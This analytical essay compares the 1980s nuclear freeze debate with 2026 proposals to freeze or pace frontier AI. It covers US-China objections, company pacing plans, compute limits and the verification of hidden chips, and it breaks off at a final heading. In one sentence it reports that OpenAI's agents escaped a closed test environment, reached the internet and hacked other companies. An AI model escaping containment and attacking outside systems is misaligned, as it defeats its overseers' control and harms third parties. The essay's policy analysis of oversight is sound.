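Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced the same American missiles as Gorbachev but did not agree to abolish their own, so the missiles alone were not enough to produce the INF Treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev had insisted on tying any deal on missiles in Europe to limits on missile defense. In February 1987 the Politburo separated the two, which made the treaty possible. The strongest argument for this step came in a memorandum by his adviser Alexander Yakovlev, which the National Security Archive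 has published. Yakovlev thought that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office, and that the initiative would offset the bad publicity from resuming Soviet nuclear tests. He did not argue from Soviet security. His reasons explain the timing better than they explain why Moscow wanted the American missiles gone.

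In 1988 Gorbachev also began reducing the Soviet armed forces unilaterally, which the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media attributes partly to an economy that could no longer support them. This contradicts the strict version of the incentive claim, that Soviet leaders cut only to avoid new American weapons. A looser version can explain the cuts if the American buildup added to the economic strain. Former Soviet leaders have denied that the buildup intimidated them, though they had reason not to admit it. Nobody has found a good way to separate the cost of matching Reagan's buildup from the cost of the Soviet system itself.

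The evidence from START is less favorable to the administration. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev wanted to sign a treaty halving strategic weapons in 1988, and one of the last obstacles was how long both sides would promise to stay in the treaty limiting missile defenses. He asked for ten years, and the Americans would not agree. By then Washington was holding up the strategic cuts at least as much as Moscow was.

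The MX also put little pressure on the Soviet Union to negotiate, because Congress paid to deploy only 50 of the 100 missiles Reagan wanted. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told a conference in Princeton in 1993 that the United States "basically" couldn't deploy land-based missiles, and that he had always seen this as a strong reason to push for START. Frank Carlucci, a former defense secretary, agreed. By their account, which appears in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the incentive worked the other way, and difficulty in building new weapons gave Washington a reason to negotiate. START I still required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles, from 308 to 154, the cut Reagan's officials had most wanted. The new American submarine missile and bombers may have helped to get it, but by 1991 the Soviet government was close to collapse.

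### Did the protesters push Reagan to negotiate?

George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that his side hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that peace through strength had worked. Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movements who interviewed many of the officials, thinks they did listen. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told him they had feared that the movement would lose them votes in Congress for new weapons and perhaps hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. McFarlane told officials from several agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days, which shows how seriously they took the movement, though they aimed to defeat it.

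Wittner's better evidence concerns the American negotiating position:

- **The zero option:** Reagan, Weinberger and Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, all connected it with antinuclear opinion in Europe. Richard Burt joked to a British campaigner that the idea came from the protesters' banners.
- **The compromise of 1983:** Shultz warned Reagan at the end of 1982 that allied governments could not withstand the pressure at home unless Washington offered something reasonable. By March he had persuaded Reagan to propose equal numbers of missiles instead of none.
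- **The 1984 campaign:** Reagan's strategist Richard Wirthlin considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability." That September Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House.

Santese (2023) argues similarly in *The SDI* that Reagan meant to build up strategic weapons before negotiating, but that public pressure in some ways forced him to announce START in May 1982, before he had the new weapons. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argued that protest helped bring Reagan into negotiations, partly by strengthening members of Congress who wanted arms control. If they are right, the freeze campaign helped produce the talks that Reagan's officials then used as an argument against a freeze.

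Skeptics point to the movement's defeats. Peterson says in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 campaign and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when he signed the INF Treaty. Peterson also notes that Reagan belonged in 1945 to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, so his dislike of them predated the freeze movement. David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the movement weakened as politicians took up its cause and made it milder. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate in 1984, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states, though voters had many other reasons to prefer Reagan.

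Maar thinks the defeat did the campaign irreparable damage. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Maar's later book, Cortright (2022) calls this overstated, because membership in other antinuclear groups kept rising and Congress later voted to cut off money for nuclear tests. Cortright ran one of those groups, so he is not a neutral judge, but Congress did hold those votes.

Protest may also have delayed an agreement. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that neither government had enough reason to compromise while opposition in Europe left the deployment in doubt. Moscow could hope to get what it wanted without making concessions. This explanation fits Soviet behavior up to November 1983 better than Wittner's does.

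There is fairly strong evidence that protest affected what Washington offered and when. The evidence that it affected Moscow's decision to accept is much weaker, although Gorbachev did tell the Politburo that separating the missile talks would be a response to world public opinion. The treaty grew out of the zero option, a proposal designed partly to calm protesters, but it also needed the missiles they were protesting against. Weinberger had at first resisted proposing the zero option because he was afraid the Soviets would accept, and Margaret Thatcher went along in the hope that they wouldn't. When Gorbachev did accept, Shultz thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to back out.

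### What if there had been a freeze in 1982?

Suppose both governments had put Forsberg's freeze into effect at the end of 1982. Negotiators could hardly have worked that fast, but the assumption simplifies the comparison.

A freeze could have left the United States worse off by preserving Moscow's lead in ICBMs, which Moscow could have used for blackmail or attack. Soviet records published since then make this unlikely, because the missiles were less accurate than Americans feared. A freeze could also have stopped the United States from pulling further ahead in warheads. By Norris and Cochran's count, it did pull further ahead until 1987, but by 1989 its lead was about half what it had been in 1982. A freeze would therefore have left the United States with a larger lead in warheads at the end of the decade than it actually had, but with less ability to destroy silos. That disadvantage matters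 only to someone who thinks the United States needed that ability.

Hidden Soviet production or better Soviet air defenses could also have hurt the United States under a freeze. Later events can't show whether they would have, because the Soviet Union never had to decide whether to obey a production ban and American bombers never had to face Soviet air defenses. A Soviet monopoly on medium-range missiles in Europe might also have given Moscow more influence there. The Soviet Union had a near-monopoly from 1976 to 1983 and failed to stop NATO's deployment. That is some evidence that a monopoly wouldn't have given Moscow much influence, but the allies knew American missiles were coming, and a freeze would have blocked them.

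A freeze would have prevented the later cuts only if Moscow's interest in them depended on weapons that the freeze would have cancelled. For strategic weapons this looks doubtful, given the Soviet economy, Gorbachev's eagerness for a treaty and his worry about missile defense. SALT II is a partial precedent. The United States kept to its limits until the end of 1986, and deactivated a missile submarine in 1985 to do so, while both sides went on negotiating cuts. But SALT II allowed new weapons, so it did not remove the Soviet incentive to negotiate that Reagan's officials had in mind.

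Wittner's explanation creates a problem for freeze supporters. If public pressure kept Washington negotiating, a freeze in 1982 might have led many marchers to stop protesting before either government had scrapped a missile. The campaign had planned the freeze as only a first step, but movements often shrink after they win something.

The SS-20s are the hardest case for the campaign, because under a freeze Gorbachev would have inherited them without any Pershing IIs to trade them for. The nearest thing to a test is what he did with shorter-range missiles in 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 957 of them, including the new SS-23, though the United States had none in service and destroyed only 169 old ones. This suggests he might have given up the SS-20s as well. However, he also wanted to remove West Germany's older Pershings, and Shultz was insisting on the right to build up to the Soviet number,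 a right that a freeze would have taken away. Gorbachev argued hard against that right in April 1987, before agreeing to eliminate the missiles.

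## Whom do Americans and Chinese say a freeze on frontier AI would favor?

In 2026, American campaigners took up the nuclear freeze as a model for stopping frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Opponents answered, much as Reagan had, that a halt would help the rival power, now China. Chinese officials, by contrast, complain that Americans who want to slow AI down really want to hold China back.

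### Campaigns that copy the nuclear freeze

Alarm about AI had grown over the summer. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September a researcher resigned from its rival Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks.

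In *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation, Lovely (2026) told opponents of AI that they didn't need to invent a new kind of movement. He thinks the nuclear freeze won support because the request was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Retired admirals and balanced-budget hawks could join pacifists in making it. He says the fears of Soviet nuclear supremacy that Reagan began to stoke in 1976 were unfounded. That is roughly right about the threat to American missile silos, but it leaves out Europe, where the Soviet Union had SS-20 missiles and NATO had nothing comparable until late 1983.

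The group Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now." Its eighteen partners included National Nurses United, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* recalls the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982 and adds that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It omits that, over the next several years, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads.

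On 30 November the news site Semafor reported on another campaign to freeze AI development. Rothman (2026) replied the next day in the conservative magazine National Review with *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. He described the campaigners as the most dogmatic opponents of AI and quoted the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Krauthammer's verdict fits the European missiles better than strategic weapons, for which it is too harsh, since a freeze in 1982 would have left the United States with a larger lead in warheads at the end of the decade than it actually had.

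### What the companies asked for in September

The heads of the leading AI companies wanted something milder than a freeze. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, in three steps:

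1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

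Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

That summer, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had already signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signers said that competitive pressure kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

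Anthropic said on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two statements are compatible if the world should prepare for a pause but not attempt one now. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

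Some American critics suspected Amodei's proposed slowdown would lock in an advantage for his own company, Anthropic. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the idea that regulation can shape AI but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

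Support from Anthropic's rivals is some evidence against this. Musk's support is weak evidence because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers. Altman's is stronger, since a slowdown that kept Anthropic ahead would hurt OpenAI. But a company that has fallen behind may also welcome time to catch up.

### Why many Americans think a halt would help China

*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." If he is right, Reagan's main argument against a freeze doesn't apply, because Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead. Americans who oppose an AI halt mostly argue instead that their country would lose its lead.

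A freeze would most clearly put the United States at a disadvantage if only American companies stopped. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes much of Amodei's thinking about China but agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. It compares such measures to unilateral disarmament and argues that they would let other countries pass America's leading companies. But the bill would also ban related exports, which would hurt foreign developers that rely on American chips.

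An agreement with China would answer this objection only if China kept it. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, doubts that rival states would trust each other enough to stop or open their most advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors. It argues that each state would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a large country even after catching it cheating. The Free Beacon also points to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine. That treaty is a poor guide to a freeze, however, because it was meant to keep weapons from spreading to new countries, while a freeze would bind the countries that already lead.

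Different kinds of halt would favor different countries. Suppose Chinese models are three months behind American ones and, without a halt, both would improve at the same speed.

| Arrangement | Position after a year | Who could object that it favors the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Only American companies stop | China is nine months of progress ahead | United States |
| Both countries' companies stop | The United States is three months of progress ahead | China |
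| Both go on at half speed | The United States has the same lead in ability, but China needs six months to cover it | China |
| Both may build up to a limit that American models have already reached | The two are level | United States |

A mutual halt that China secretly broke would have the same result as the first row. If both sides complied, a mutual halt would preserve the American lead, so it is China that could strictly charge that a freeze locks in its disadvantage, as the Soviet Union could in 1964. The American objection is strong against a unilateral halt or a limit that lets China draw level, but weak against a mutual freeze that Americans can verify.

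Opinions about a slower pace show the same confusion. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) appeared on 16 September, three days after a Chinese state newspaper attacked the same plan as an attempt to contain China. The two were reacting to different parts of the plan, in which Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

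Some American safety advocates deliberately combine AI guardrails with export controls. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the "America First AI Policy" of Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI. Proposing both lets advocates tell other conservatives that the United States will stay ahead, but it gives China less reason to join a freeze.

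### What Chinese officials and scholars object to

Chinese leaders had complained about American dominance in AI before anyone at the leading companies proposed a slowdown. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI.

Amodei's essay drew a sharper response. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, and asked Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War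 script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI." Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese researcher who comments on technology policy, told the Global Times that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, yet proposed to restrict its chips, computing power and models and openly sought to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom the newspaper also interviewed, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

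Xiang had a point. Amodei wrote that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he wanted to keep the chip controls. He said he aimed to preserve the lead, but if the controls work as he hopes, they will widen it, because Chinese companies will have less computing power to train and run AI models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to China while the United States restricted Chinese access to that computing power.

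In the quotations above, the officials and researchers objected to slowing down under chip controls. None said that a halt by itself would make American dominance permanent, so it is unclear whether China would accept a mutual slowdown if the United States lifted the controls, or would still refuse to stop while it was behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, writes that he doesn't expect Beijing to pause while American firms lead, or Washington to accept a freeze if it can't confirm that China is observing it.

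The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's risks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. It also welcomed the description of the US-China relationship as one of "strategic stability," a term Americans and Soviets used for a nuclear balance in which neither side had reason to strike first.

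### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed one practical step, a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and said both sides would use Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

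Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government announced any limit on what its companies could build.

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hot line. That comparison supports only modest hopes, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hot line in 1963 and Moscow turned down Johnson's proposed freeze the next year. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared how much AI mattered to their competition with each other, which she thought made aggressive joint action very difficult.

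### How far behind is China?

The size of the American lead affects every argument about a halt, and accounts of it differ. Trump says the United States is ahead. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. According to Axios, China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

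If the two countries' models are nearly level, a mutual halt would lock in little advantage for either side, so China would have less reason to object to it. But Americans would have more reason to fear stopping alone, because Chinese companies could pass them sooner.

Comparisons of published models leave out things that could move the estimate in either direction:

- **Unreleased models.** American laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. Anthropic had not released its Claude Mythos model when it announced in April that the model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The gap between the best models inside each country may be wider than the public one.
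- **Closed Chinese models.** Chinese companies may also have better models than those they publish, which would make China's true gap smaller.
- **Copying.** In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own on the American models' outputs. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and the method common. If distillation explains much of the progress, Chinese companies might slow down when American ones do, and the first row of the table above would overstate China's gain.
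- **Compute.** A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. If a freeze covered models but not chips, this advantage could keep growing.

A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. If scores on some test rise by 2 points a month, a three-month lead equals 6 points. If progress speeds up to 6 points a month, the same lead equals 18. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If so, a freeze now would preserve a larger difference in ability than a freeze a year ago with the same gap in months, and China would have more reason to object.

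Bauschard asks the more basic question of what it means to lead in AI. He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why people who compare models say so little about manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and how fast a country puts AI to use. His questions resemble McGeorge Bundy's doubts about what a lead in warheads could achieve. If a lead of a few months has little practical use, neither country gives up much by letting the other keep it. Amodei's plan and the American fear of a halt both depend on such a lead being useful.

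### The companies' later proposals

During the week of the summit, OpenAI asked governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats and newly found vulnerabilities, according to ABC News. Sharing warnings would not limit what American or Chinese companies could build, so it would not lock in either country's lead.

In his November essay, Amodei went further and outlined a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess their models' risks and accept testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI without meaningful human control. He says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

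Speed limits would be less drastic than a freeze, because companies could go on building models. The limits would first restrain the companies closest to automating their own research, and Amodei says Anthropic is among the companies that have begun to do this. Companies further behind could gain on the leaders until they reached the limit too. Chinese companies could use that time to narrow the gap if they accepted the same limit, but if they stayed out, they could exceed it without showing anyone their safeguards.

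## Which parts of the nuclear case carry over to AI?

Reagan's officials made claims about advantage, timing and incentives that each have a counterpart in the argument about frontier AI. The claim about who is ahead carries over well, except that the United States is now in front. The claim about timing is much weaker for models, which companies replace every few months, but not for chips and data centers. The claim about incentives depends on whether the side that is behind expects to catch up.

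### Who is ahead?

As with missiles, who is ahead depends on the measure. American companies have the best models, by a margin of months. Their lead in compute is much larger. The United States has roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centers need a lot of it.

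| Measure | Leader | Effect of a freeze on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | United States | Holds the gap where it is |
| Compute | United States, about seven to one | None, so the gap could grow |
| Electricity | China | None |
| Deployment in factories, offices and armies | Disputed | None, so either side could pull ahead |

A freeze on AI models would stop competition where the United States and China are closest and let it continue elsewhere. Opponents of the nuclear freeze similarly complained that it would leave Soviet air defenses unrestricted, but with AI both countries could make this kind of complaint. A Chinese official could object that American companies would keep adding chips, and an American official could object that China would keep building power plants and deploying existing models.

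### Cycles of months

In the nuclear example, each country replaced its force every 20 years, and the lead switched between them every ten. Suppose AI developers A and B each release a model every six months, three months apart, and both improve by 2 points a month on some test. The last column shows what happens if B is as fast as A but works three months behind.

| Month | A's latest model | B's, if equally advanced | B's, if three months behind |
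|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| 3 | 100 | 106 | 100 |
| 6 | 112 | 106 | 100 |
| 9 | 112 | 118 | 112 |

If two developers are equally advanced, the one that released a model last leads by 6 points, and the lead reverses after three months. A developer that objects to the date of a freeze can therefore ask for a short delay, whereas an American who wanted to wait for Trident II in 1982 was asking for eight years. Long talks would also span several releases, so nobody could know at the start who would be ahead at signing.

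The date of a freeze matters more to a developer that is behind on average. B trails A by 12 points just after A releases a model and draws level just after releasing its own, so a freeze can lock in twice B's average disadvantage or none. Both developers would rush to release a model before the deadline, much as William Hyland expected both governments to rush to make warhead material while they negotiated a nuclear freeze.

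Compute changes more slowly. A large data center can take a year or more to build, and a new chip factory takes longer. If A opens a data center next month and B plans to open an equal one ten months later, a ban in the third month leaves A ahead for as long as it lasts. China has the most to lose from such a ban, because it is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors. A halt on chipmaking would stop China's program before it was finished, as Johnson's 1964 freeze would have stopped the SS-9 and SS-11.

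### Reasons to agree

Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. This is close to Reagan's claim that Moscow would negotiate only under pressure. But such a threat works only if Washington would lift the pressure in return. Amodei would keep the export controls in any case, and controls that Washington refuses to trade away can't win a Chinese concession. The Federation of American Scientists had made the same complaint about the MX missile.

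Pressure may matter less than what China expects to happen without a deal. If the leading developer gains 3 points a month because its AI speeds up its research, while the follower gains 2, a 6-point gap grows to 18 points in a year. A follower that expects this should want a freeze now, even if the freeze leaves it in second place. A follower that expects to catch up using cheaper methods should refuse, as Moscow did in 1964.

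China's reading of the Cold War may also count against a deal. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one unnamed person's remark, but it suggests that citing the nuclear precedent is a poor way to argue for a freeze in Beijing.

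Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other. She proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both can enforce, because restraint is rational only for a side confident that the other is restrained too. The Center for American Progress also bases cooperation on self-interest, but it warns that important groups may not take part until one of the governments treats slowing down as at least possible.

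### Four places to draw the line

An agreement could freeze each developer at its current level, let the others catch up to the leader but not pass it, or set a common limit above or below today's best models. These designs favor different countries, and the results also depend on compute.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100, the follower's scores 94, and both improve by 2 points a month, so the follower is three months behind. The leader has seven times as many chips. Developers can also use chips to improve a finished model's answers, by letting it reason for longer or try several solutions. Suppose each doubling of compute per question adds 3 points. If both developers answer the same number of questions, the leader can use seven times the compute on each one. That is about 2.8 doublings, which adds about 8 points to its lead.

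| Arrangement | Leader's model after a year | Follower's model after a year | Gap between models | Gap including compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 124 | 118 | 6 | 14 |
| Each frozen at its own level | 100 | 94 | 6 | 14 |
| Follower may reach the leader's level | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Common limit of 112 | 112 | 112 | 0 | 8 |

Freezing each developer at its own level keeps the whole American lead. Letting the follower catch up closes the gap between models, but the leader's chips would still put it 8 points ahead, more than the original gap of 6. Under a common limit of 112, the leader reaches the limit after six months and the follower after nine, so the leader keeps its advantage for a while and then has to wait. A common limit is the easiest design for companies to accept, but it gives the least protection if models that score 112 are dangerous.

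To close the remaining gap, China would need a right to match American compute, like the right Reagan sought at Reykjavik to match Soviet missiles. American export controls exist to prevent China from catching up in this way. A cap on chips would preserve the seven-to-one ratio, and leaving chips uncapped could let it grow.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any training run of more than 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Their limit is below the frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 operations. Developers could keep running existing models, which don't wear out as missiles do, so the better American models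 would remain in use. Scher and colleagues still list losing the American lead as a drawback of their plan. But they think that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

### What a limit on training would miss

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He would base the limits on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, and on other measurements.

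Models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

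In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Forsberg had made the same complaint about SALT. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may find some limits more convenient than others, but the scores support Kaplan's point about loss.

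Comparing companies raises a dispute like the earlier one over whether to count launchers or warheads. Loss is usually averaged over tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could manipulate the measure, but they still think such a limit would do some good as one part of a larger agreement.

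A different weakness of a limit on training compute is that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^24 today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that experts regularly lower the limit, using tests of what models can do. Governments would then have to renegotiate the limit for as long as research continued.

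Distillation would undermine a freeze that held each developer at its own level. The follower could pay to use the leader's frozen model and train on its answers until the gap had mostly closed. The leader could prevent this only by restricting who uses its best product, at a commercial cost. For similar reasons, the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

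A durable freeze would therefore have to cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation, research on algorithms and probably chips. It would be comprehensive in Forsberg's sense and would face the same difficulty she did, because the activities it most needs to cover are also the hardest to inspect.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They divide the task into three parts:

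- **Watching known chips.** Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would show what a data center was doing. If doubts remained, the authorities could cut its power.
- **Tracking new chips.** This looks feasible because so few companies make the chips and the machines behind them.
- **Finding chips that someone has hidden.** They consider this the weakest part.

Data center size can be measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site with more than 10,000 H100s and missed all four with fewer. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

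How much this matters depends on the limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed, a hidden site would break the limits in the proposals after the following times:

| Hidden H100s | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 600 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 60 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
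| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

If a limit on training compute were low enough to stop today's models, a site too small for satellites to identify could violate it. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban holding more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, because 16 chips would need about four years to reach the limit they propose. A limit of 10^27 operations is much easier to enforce but permits far more capable models. Similarly, hidden warheads would have mattered more the smaller the American and Soviet arsenals were.

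Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, which intelligence agencies could probably improve on. They leave open two questions that dominated the nuclear debate: how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after one caught the other cheating.

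### Checking research

Scher (2026) addresses the harder problem of algorithms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He cites a study that found researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find all the machines of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone advancing the frontier would eventually need more chips, which helps inspectors.

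His paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, some of which aren't ready for use. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, AI tools that screen a company's code, and auditors who work in its offices full time, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. He also suggests searches at short notice, which the treaty banning chemical weapons already allows, though no country has ever requested one.

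People may be the best source of evidence about violations, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. He guesses, speculatively, that a ban would cut such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. This figure would go out of date if AI did most of the research. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than scientists, and offers of asylum for informants and their families would not apply to them. But governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal objections.

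The access that Anthropic has given outside evaluators is the closest thing to a working inspection in AI, and secrecy has already limited what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. American contractors resisted Soviet inspectors in 1987 for similar reasons. The conflict between inspection and secrecy is sharper in AI because an inspector may learn a better training method that a rival could use almost at once.

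Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Rivals would learn much less from these figures than from the methods behind them, but outsiders would need to see the underlying records to know that the figures were accurate.

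### Where the comparison misleads

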